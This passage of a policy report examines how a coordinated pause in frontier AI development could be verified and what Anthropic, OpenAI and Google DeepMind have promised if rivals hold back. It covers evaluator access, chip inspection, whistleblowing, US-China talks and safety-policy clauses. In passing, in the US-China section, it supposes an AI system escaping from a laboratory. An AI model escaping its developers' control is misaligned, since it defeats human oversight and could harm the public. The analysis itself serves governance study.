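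According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. These terms were still better than those for an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Those reviewers could read only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it did not remove anything.

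Redactions would do less harm to a check on a pause, because a rival needs to know only whether Anthropic has any training runs under way, not what they look like. An evaluator can answer that without revealing research secrets. The rival would have to trust the evaluator, which would be easier if the same organisation worked inside both companies. METR has reviewed one of OpenAI's systems, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations at OpenAI.

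A slowdown is much harder to confirm than a stop. METR's best estimate was that scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised its rivals that it would return to the earlier pace, evaluators with eleven weeks of unusually good access might not have been able to tell whether it had done so.

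Evaluators can also miss what the company doesn't show them. One remedy is to account for every chip. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators monitor how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. If a company stops training, the chips it used for training must be idle, serving customers or doing something else it can name. But if a company has a million chips as fast as the H100 and auditors can account for 98% of their time, the missing 2% is equivalent to 20,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than five months.

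### Inspecting chips and protecting informants

Anthropic's June essay argues that checking whether others have paused is harder than counting missiles. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and the chips and electricity they need have many innocent uses. The temptation to cheat is enormous, because a developer that carries on while the others pause could take the lead. Anthropic thinks that even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying that everyone has complied, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as proof that rivals can check on each other. Under that treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors watched those of a factory in Utah. The company warns that such arrangements took decades to build.

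To verify a pause, data centre owners would report where their chips were, and inspectors would visit to count them and check what they were being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they hold. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and test whether the fingerprints match the training that the owner declared. They wouldn't need to examine many, because if a developer diverted 1% of its chips to a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip.

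Sampling fails if the secret chips are in an undeclared building. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling, which is too little to distinguish it reliably from an ordinary data centre. The cluster would need about nine and a half months to perform a training run of 10^26 operations. After a year of sixfold algorithmic progress, it could train an equally capable model in about seven weeks. A hidden cluster may therefore become a serious threat during a pause, even if it seems harmless at the start.

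*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes extremely low limits on computing. Its draft treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, and would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform that many operations. The drawback is that inspectors would have to keep track of a great many small clusters belonging to universities and ordinary businesses.

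Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more optimistic about verification for clusters of thousands of chips. They describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside the chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. A side that wanted to cheat undetected would have to defeat every approach in use. But much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to break it.

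Whistleblowers could reveal a secret training run without any new technology. Suppose that 200 people know about the run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it during a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will report it is 87%. With only 20 people, it falls to 18%. As models do more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a run, which makes whistleblowing less reliable. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff responsible for managing the gravest risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It might not protect an engineer who reveals that the company has broken a promise to its competitors.

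### Companies under one government

Existing ties would help American companies check on one another. They hire from the same small group of researchers, buy chips from the same suppliers and answer to the same courts. In September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A government could also require each company to report its largest training runs to it, with penalties for lying. Competitors would then not have to exchange sensitive information directly and risk breaking competition law.

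There is no agreement about who does the checking. Constantin pointed out that OpenAI's latest proposal for common limits does not specify who would check that laboratories comply or what would happen to one that did not. Embedded evaluators currently work at the invitation of the companies they examine. A company could ask them to leave, though its rivals would reasonably take that as a sign that it had resumed training.

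### The United States and China

American courts and regulators cannot compel a Chinese laboratory to open its records, and an evaluator with an employee's access to a frontier developer would be well placed to spy on it. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show inspectors from Beijing the evidence it removed from METR's report, and Chinese companies would be equally wary of Americans. A workable system would therefore have to confirm that large clusters were idle or running only existing models, without exposing the models. Baker and colleagues want separate monitoring devices to do this, and engineers from both countries would have to be satisfied that neither side had tampered with them.

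Whistleblowers would also be less dependable. The Soviet scientist who exposed the scale of his country's biological weapons programme defected 17 years after his government signed the treaty banning such weapons.

The talks in the autumn of 2026 did not reach the question of how to verify a pause. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel, which he called a hotline. It could be valuable if an AI system escaped from a laboratory in either country. But each government chooses what to report, so neither can tell from a lack of reports whether the other is training.

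In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again, in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China stated that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. Neither government has announced a definition of a pause, an exchange of data about chips or a right to inspect anything, but they have established a place where they could begin to negotiate these things.

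### How much certainty is enough

No verification system will catch every breach, but a conditional pause only needs one that catches cheats before they have gained enough to matter. If a developer with a three-month lead stops completely and its rival continues at half its normal pace, perhaps because it can hide only a small cluster, the developer stays ahead for six months. If AI has doubled the rival's speed, the lead lasts six weeks. Quarterly inspections would be frequent enough for the slow rival but too infrequent to rely on for the fast one.

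Repeated checks also deter better than a single one. If each monthly inspection had a 30% chance of finding a secret run, the run would go undetected 49% of the time over two months, but only 12% over six. In the invented dilemma described earlier, six months of inspections would be enough to make cheating not worth the risk, even with the larger reward for racing alone, but they would not help an honest developer that lost its lead in the first six weeks.

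A breach becomes more dangerous the longer the pause lasts. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused improvements in algorithms would build up, much like the hardware overhang described earlier, and that a company that broke the agreement could exploit them all at once. After a year of sixfold gains, one month of forbidden training would achieve as much as six months at the start of the pause. Inspectors who once had weeks to find a breach would then have only days. The agreement could slow this buildup by also restricting research on algorithms, but that research needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run and would be the easiest part of the work to hide.

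## What AI companies have promised to do if their rivals hold back

Verifying that rivals have stopped is useful only if a company must then stop too. No frontier developer has published a plain promise to stop if its rivals do. Anthropic comes closest, in an appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's older promise to assist a rival close to AGI covers a much narrower case. Some company policies also allow the company to relax its own safeguards if a rival is careless. In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories made a series of public offers to slow down together, but several of these offers contain no commitment.

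### Anthropic's promise of 2023 and its exceptions

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for instance, was for models that could help people make biological weapons. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety work.

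The promise depended on Anthropic's own models, with an exception for reckless rivals that was very narrow in 2023. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions if a rogue state, for example, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if more AI would help stop it. The company would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as it could.

In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened the exception. It now applied if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would also acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them. This change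 put the ceding-ground argument into Anthropic's policy more than a year before the company dropped its promise to pause.

The rest of the policy was still strict on paper. Under the section "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling" in version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic would use interim measures if it could not provide a required safeguard at once. If those measures were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model of similar or greater capability until its security was good enough.

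Anthropic brought in its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Version 2.2 of its policy also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. That may be right, but the company's promise was looser than it seemed, because it could redefine a safeguard in the month the safeguard was due.

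### The rewrite of February 2026

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, its reasons for replacing the policy included both competition and the difficulty of knowing when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

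Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But uncertain results made the case weak, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own higher standards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which thinks that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a better reason for the change than competition by itself. A developer that promises to stop until it has a safeguard nobody can build alone may have promised to stop indefinitely, and the argument that pausing cedes ground to rivals is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said that this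 would have undermined the policy's spirit.

The timing was still awkward, because the more demanding levels were no longer remote when Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop for them. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause, because the old policy required only a written case that the company had dealt with the main risks of a misaligned model, and Anthropic published a report of that kind anyway.

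### What Appendix A promises

Version 3.0 has an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", that describes three situations in which Anthropic's conduct will depend on what other companies do. Anthropic promises a delay in two of them, but only for models past the automated-research threshold.

Anthropic's promise applies when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one too. The company calls this situation "Anthropic in the lead". It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and deployment until it has done so. The delay can end early if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead, which is a weaker standard than the clear evidence needed for the promise to apply.

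This is also the closest the policy comes to a promise to pause if others do. If every rival verifiably stopped before building a highly capable model, Anthropic would have clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, so it could not go ahead with its own unless it could show that the risk was contained. But if two rivals already had such models when they stopped, Anthropic would not be in the lead, and the promise would not apply.

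The situation "Competitors have strong safety measures" is meant for a closer race. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or soon will, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.

A rival that has paused because it can't make its model safe does not clearly meet this condition, though Anthropic might decide that pausing is enough to contain the risk. A joint pause would be most valuable if several companies had dangerous models and none knew how to control them, but the wording doesn't clearly require Anthropic to join one in that case.

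Anthropic calls the remaining situation "General upleveling", meaning raising standards across the industry. It applies if even one competitor has adopted a safeguard that works significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it for no more effort or money than the competitor spent. The model need not be highly capable. Anthropic then promises to make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily to delay. For example, if OpenAI adopted a much better way to monitor its agents, Anthropic would have to try to match it unless doing so was harder or more expensive for Anthropic than it had been for OpenAI.

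| Situation | What Anthropic must know about rivals | What it promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can argue that risk is contained | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
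| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one rival has a significantly better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Close race with a careless rival | – | Nothing specific | No |

The appendix doesn't name anyone to decide which situation applies. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic assigns questions of interpretation to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee. That officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for development to continue. Outside experts must review the company's report if it concerns highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important evidence from the public version. These experts can publish their criticisms but can't stop the company from going ahead.

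### The case that the appendix leaves out

None of the promised delays applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. They also don't apply when Anthropic can't tell how careful a competitor is, because it has to match its rivals only if it has evidence that they are safe. If five rivals mattered and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have evidence about all five only about a third of the time.

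Late 2026 looks a lot like the case the promises don't cover. With OpenAI and Google so close behind, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. If OpenAI's chief scientist is right that no laboratory can responsibly keep up full speed for much longer, it is hard to believe that every rival can argue that the risk is contained. This gap is also starting to matter in practice, because METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic puts the company near the threshold at which the promises begin to apply.

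If Anthropic concludes that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, but justifies continuing partly because its own systems add relatively little, it must explain in a report how that comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect its mission, must both approve the report.

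This makes the ceding-ground argument harder to use casually, because executives have to write it down and persuade people who don't run the company day to day. But Anthropic hasn't specified any level of risk at which the board or the Trust would have to say no.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the three situations. In version 3.1, on April 2, it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even if the policy did not require one. It said this had always been true and did not significantly change the policy. Rivals can't rely on Anthropic's freedom to pause, or on version 3.4, where Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

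The changes to the definition of a highly capable model may matter more. Readers had found the original wording unclear, because AI could double researchers' productivity without doubling overall progress. Anthropic explained in April that it meant overall progress, and in July it revised the definition to exclude AI tools that merely keep progress steady. Both steps are reasonable, but together they mean that a model could be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research before either promise to delay applied.

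Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to ask for an outside review and to approve the reviewers. This modestly improves the checks on Anthropic's judgement, though the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make most decisions.

### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that covers other developers building or releasing a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a developer has done this, it may lower its own requirements for the capability in question.

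OpenAI committed to making such a change only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and announces it publicly. It also committed to staying more protective than the other developer and sharing information to support that claim.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires it to do more if everyone else is careful, whereas OpenAI's clause allows it to do less if one company is careless. A clause like OpenAI's also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and two companies stood at eight when a third released a similar model at three. If the two careful companies both had this clause, each could in principle drop to four and still be more protective than the third. The limit on increasing overall risk should prevent some of that, but OpenAI itself judges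 whether it is staying within the limit.

The public announcement is a safeguard because journalists and employees would notice. Google DeepMind's clause has no equivalent safeguard. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company presented its protections as recommendations for the industry and noted that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others would have to do so, how it would find out, or how far it could weaken its own protections.

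Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments contain no condition about rivals. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

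Taken literally, the Seoul promise would require a signatory to stop even if a careless competitor continued. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it can't unilaterally commit to industry-wide standards, or with OpenAI's freedom to relax its safeguards. These positions don't strictly contradict the promise, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can presumably take its rivals into account when it does. But that discretion makes the promise much weaker than it sounds, and nobody has the power to enforce it.

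### The offers of 2026

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought so. The condition was extremely demanding, since any country could prevent it from being met. His answer to this hypothetical question shows what he would prefer but doesn't commit Google to anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the next month that both he and Amodei had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

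In June, Anthropic went a little further, saying it would expect to hold back if the other leading companies verifiably did. A company can fail to do what it expected without breaking its word. But an expectation is still more than a preference, because Anthropic would have to explain why it hadn't stopped if its rivals had.

The condition was also demanding. According to Quartz, Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Even if OpenAI, Google and Meta all paused and let inspectors in, Anthropic could still say the condition was unmet because no foreign laboratory had joined. This is stricter than a short pause requires, because American developers appear to be at least three months ahead of Chinese ones.

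Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told CNN that his position was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The comparison is not quite right, because each company can slow down on its own, as the pauses that summer showed, but the industry has no way for all of them to slow down together.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July was a request to the American government, and its signatories promised nothing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

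Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which may partly explain why the statement requires so little of the companies. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". One count quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Nate Soares, who wants development to stop, complained that the statement played down the danger with the phrase "emerging risks" when many of the signatories feared something far worse.

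Only one of the three steps Amodei proposed in September, the one on embedded evaluators, was a promise. Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress in democratic countries require agreement from other companies, and coordination with authoritarian countries is a matter for governments. Amodei also stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so a company could accept his whole plan without pausing.

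The White House accord of the same month also included a pledge to work with outside evaluators, which does not commit companies to slowing down. In October, Anthropic set a goal of publishing a proposed policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, yet the same day he announced that his own company was holding back models. He also wants Congress to make pauses possible. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he discussed two ways to slow AI by law. One would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. The other, which he prefers, would stop a company from training or deploying a new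 model until it had safeguards to match. A federal centre would decide when that was necessary.

These views are consistent if he objects to a general halt but not to stopping a particular company whose safeguards have fallen behind. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, but only for itself, whereas this would apply to every company. His statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely does not depend on what other companies do, but it includes no test for reaching that conclusion.

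OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this a commitment every frontier laboratory should be willing to make, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The limits they propose could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

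Read literally, the sentence about never building superintelligence is unconditional, so OpenAI would have to give it up even if a rival was about to build it recklessly. But the company hasn't described what surrendering control would look like or who would decide that it was about to happen. The shared limits are a proposal to rivals, and OpenAI describes its essay as a starting point for common standards.

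| Offer | What has to happen first | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | Every other company and country pauses | Preference |
| Anthropic, June | Other leading developers verifiably hold back | Expectation, short of a promise |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing | Request to the US government |
| Amodei, September: embedded evaluators | Nothing | Promise, which Anthropic has begun to keep |
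| Amodei, September: limits on pace | Companies agree, with some legal help | Proposal to rivals and governments |
| White House accord, September | Nothing known | Pledge about outside evaluators |
| Amodei, November: pauses for unsafe training | Congress passes a law | Request to government |
| OpenAI, November: shared limits | Laboratories agree on them | Proposal to rivals |

Antitrust law is one obstacle the companies cite, since an agreement among competitors to slow down could be illegal without the government's support.

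### Is a promise worth anything if its condition is never met?

An obvious criticism is that these offers cost nothing to make. Anyone can offer to pause if every country in the world does, because that won't happen. If a pause would cost a company $10 billion and its condition has a 1% chance of being met, the expected cost of the promise is $100 million, and the company gets the good publicity immediately.

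This is less damaging than it sounds, because a company that makes a conditional promise is supposed to give up little when rivals don't join. Such a promise is better judged by whether the company has chosen a condition that rivals could realistically meet, and whether it is trying to bring that about. Anthropic does reasonably well on effort. It has given evaluators access, published unusually detailed figures about unreleased models and argued for legislation that would bind it as well as its competitors. It does worse on the condition, because it hasn't said which companies have to stop, for how long, or what evidence would satisfy it. Hassabis's answer at Davos does poorly on both.

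A company could make its offer to stop more credible to rivals by naming the developers that must stop first and committing to follow within a fixed period, such as 14 days, after an agreed evaluator confirms that they have stopped. None of the 2026 offers does this.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

In February, Anthropic withdrew the industry's best-known promise to pause when competition grew fiercer, which gives rivals a stronger reason for doubt. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally.

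One defence is that Anthropic never claimed the policy was permanent. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published on the day of the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably.

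The defence is a mostly fair answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's promises are reliable. If Anthropic was always free to withdraw its promise to pause, it is equally free to withdraw the promises in Appendix A. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so a rival relying on the old one might get no warning. The National Popular Vote compact handles this much better, by delaying withdrawals close to an election. Anthropic could similarly promise six months' notice before weakening any commitment about competitors.

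Anthropic also argues that honest, achievable promises are better than impressive ones it might have to break. It says the original policy worked in important ways, by pushing its staff to build stronger safeguards and encouraging other companies to imitate it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But if rivals copied the promise in 2023, they might also take its withdrawal as permission to weaken their own.

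Since then, the company has shown more restraint than it promised, taking steps that Appendix A did not require. In November it held back the general release of new models because its classifiers, which detect and block misuse, were not good enough. It also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

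Outsiders had trouble working out what Anthropic had delayed. CyberScoop described a six-week delay to a model's release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reported that Anthropic was putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The release and training delays were separate measures announced together. The confusion illustrates why a promise to match a rival's pause needs to specify which activity must stop.

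It is also unclear how much the company sacrificed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though they had been volatile and the news may not have been the only reason. If investors reward a six-week delay, rivals can't infer from it that Anthropic would accept a six-month one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by events.

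### Do the leaders gain from slowing everyone down?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei should not set the pace of AI development, because his company is winning the race. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf grants that the concern may be sincere, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if every executive means well.

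Amodei came close to conceding part of this when he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is much more attractive to the leading company than to a newcomer.

He answers that he wants rules that would constrain Anthropic too. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter laws, and he thinks people should still be able to sue companies that comply with AI rules for the harm they cause. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. A company interested only in protecting its position would probably ask for less demanding rules. But these positions are still compatible with self-interest, because a large company can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a small one.

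Who gains depends largely on how the slowdown works. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its rival, and the law makes every company wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Both companies are delayed, and the leader stays roughly three months ahead. If the companies instead agree not to exceed the capability of the leader's current model, the rival can keep going until it catches up three months later.

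Anthropic, which has the top-ranked public model, has proposed waiting periods. OpenAI, which is slightly behind on that ranking, has proposed limits on capability. Each proposal suits the company that made it, though this may be a coincidence. Amodei's preferred kind of pause, which would require companies to stop training when their safeguards fall behind their models, is an exception. It would often stop the company with the most capable model first, and at present that is probably his own.

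## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI made a far more drastic promise in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory without a commercial arm. Its Charter, published that April, sets out the principles it uses to pursue its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

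In what this report calls the assist clause, OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

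### What each phrase would require

The Charter names nobody to decide whether a rival qualifies, so OpenAI would have to decide for itself, presumably through its board.

"Value-aligned" probably means that the rival shares OpenAI's mission. The best evidence would be who controls the rival and what its governing documents require of them. Anthropic has a trust to protect its mission, which makes it a better candidate than a military project. But depending on how strictly the term is read, it could cover any company that says AGI should benefit everyone, or exclude every company with shareholders, including OpenAI in its present form.

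It is easier to judge whether a rival is "safety-conscious" now than in 2018, because frontier developers publish safety policies and accounts of their incidents, and outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic. However, the term describes an attitude, so a rival could qualify by taking safety very seriously even if it had no idea how to control what it was building, and OpenAI's promise to help it finish would still apply.

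Judging whether a rival "comes close" requires forecasting. Relevant evidence would include how much paid work its models can do unaided, how quickly they are improving and how much computing power it has. The rival's unreleased models matter most, and OpenAI can't see those unless the rival cooperates.

"Before we do" also requires comparing the rival's chances with OpenAI's. If OpenAI gives a rival a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 60%, the rival meets the example trigger but isn't ahead, so OpenAI can keep competing. OpenAI would make this comparison itself, and few companies expect a rival to beat them.

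The example trigger is also ambiguous, because "success" could mean building AGI first or building it at all. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals are equally capable, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of the three builds AGI within two years. Each then has a 30% chance of being first, so neither rival qualifies under the first meaning. If their chances of building it at all are independent, each has about a 54% chance of doing so, and both rivals qualify under the second.

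"Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI would stop training more capable models but keep selling ChatGPT, or that it would leave the market. The clause is about a race in late-stage development, which favours the narrower reading. The rival would have the most reason to check whether OpenAI had stopped, and it would need the same kinds of evidence as for any pause.

"Start assisting" covers everything from sharing safety research to handing over chips, model weights and money. Outsiders could measure a transfer of computing power fairly easily. Staff are harder to transfer, because nobody can order researchers to work for a competitor.

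The case-by-case agreements would need consent from the rival, and probably from OpenAI's main investors and competition regulators. Leaving the specifics open makes the clause easier to adapt but also easier to escape, because courts are generally reluctant to enforce a promise to reach an agreement later.

### Why joining a rival could be safer than pausing

In the earlier two-company example, the careful company's risk of causing a catastrophe was 5%, its rival's was 15% and the total risk was 9%. If the rival stops competing and joins the careful company, total risk falls to 5%, and perhaps to 2% if the careful company takes more time without a competitor. If the careful company joins its rival instead, total risk rises to 15%, or 10% if the rival slows down. Joining forces reduces risk only if the remaining project's risk is below 9%, which is why the clause is limited to safety-conscious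 projects.

The argument that restraint cedes ground to rivals applies differently to the assist clause than to a pause. Under the clause, a careful runner-up would put its people and computing power behind a careful leader instead of leaving them idle. This difference matters most when a careless company is also in the race.

Suppose a careful leader has a 40% chance of being first, and a careful runner-up and a careless third company have 30% each. Each careful company has a 5% risk, and the careless one has a 15% risk. Suppose also that if the runner-up pauses alone, its chance is split equally between the other two.

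| What the careful runner-up does | Leader's chance of being first | Leader's risk | Careless company's chance of being first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 40% | 5% | 30% | 8% |
| Pauses alone | 55% | 5% | 45% | 9.5% |
| Joins the leader, which speeds up | 80% | 5% | 20% | 7% |
| Joins the leader, which spends the help on safety | 70% | 2% | 30% | 5.9% |

The pause increases risk, and the merger reduces it only because the leader uses the extra resources well. If the merged company were neither faster nor safer than the two careful companies had been separately, total risk would stay at 8%. The careless company accounts for about three-quarters of the risk that remains in the best case. A merger can't remove that risk unless the careless company joins or the merged company gets so far ahead that the careless one no longer matters.

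### What could go wrong

A company that is behind has an incentive to find fault with the rival it is judging. OpenAI could decide that Anthropic was not careful enough, or that OpenAI's next model would retake the lead, and it might sincerely believe either. An outside panel would be a better judge, but it would need confidential information from both companies.

The promise might also encourage the race it is supposed to end. If rivals believed that OpenAI would hand its resources to the first safety-conscious project to come within two years of AGI, they would have more reason to hurry towards that point. The requirement to be safety-conscious limits this effect, but a company could meet that requirement with good policies and still work too fast.

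The promise binds only OpenAI. Anthropic has not promised to assist OpenAI in return, although it has promised that if it is clearly in the lead, it will delay a dangerous model. The assist clause doesn't require the rival to use OpenAI's help for safety, so OpenAI would have to insist on that when negotiating the agreement. But a one-sided promise avoids the deadlock in which each company waits for the other to commit.

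If two rivals qualified, OpenAI would have to choose one or divide its help between them. Helping both might leave them racing each other with more resources, while helping only one could frighten the other into cutting corners on safety, especially if that other rival were in another country.

Merging also concentrates power, and the Charter commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AGI that do so unduly. A merged OpenAI and Anthropic would control two of the three top-ranked model families. Merging would also leave fewer independent teams that could notice a mistake. If the leader's method for controlling its models had a hidden flaw, a separate laboratory with different methods might catch it, while staff who joined the leader might adopt its assumptions.

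### Amodei's demand and Microsoft's veto

The Charter's commitment fits with how OpenAI's leaders used to describe their purpose. Brockman said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign by lawyers and former staff against OpenAI's restructuring). Under the Charter, OpenAI can also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. But the Charter also says that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge, because advocating safety without building AI would not be enough. The two ideas are compatible if OpenAI competes until a suitable project overtakes it and then stops.

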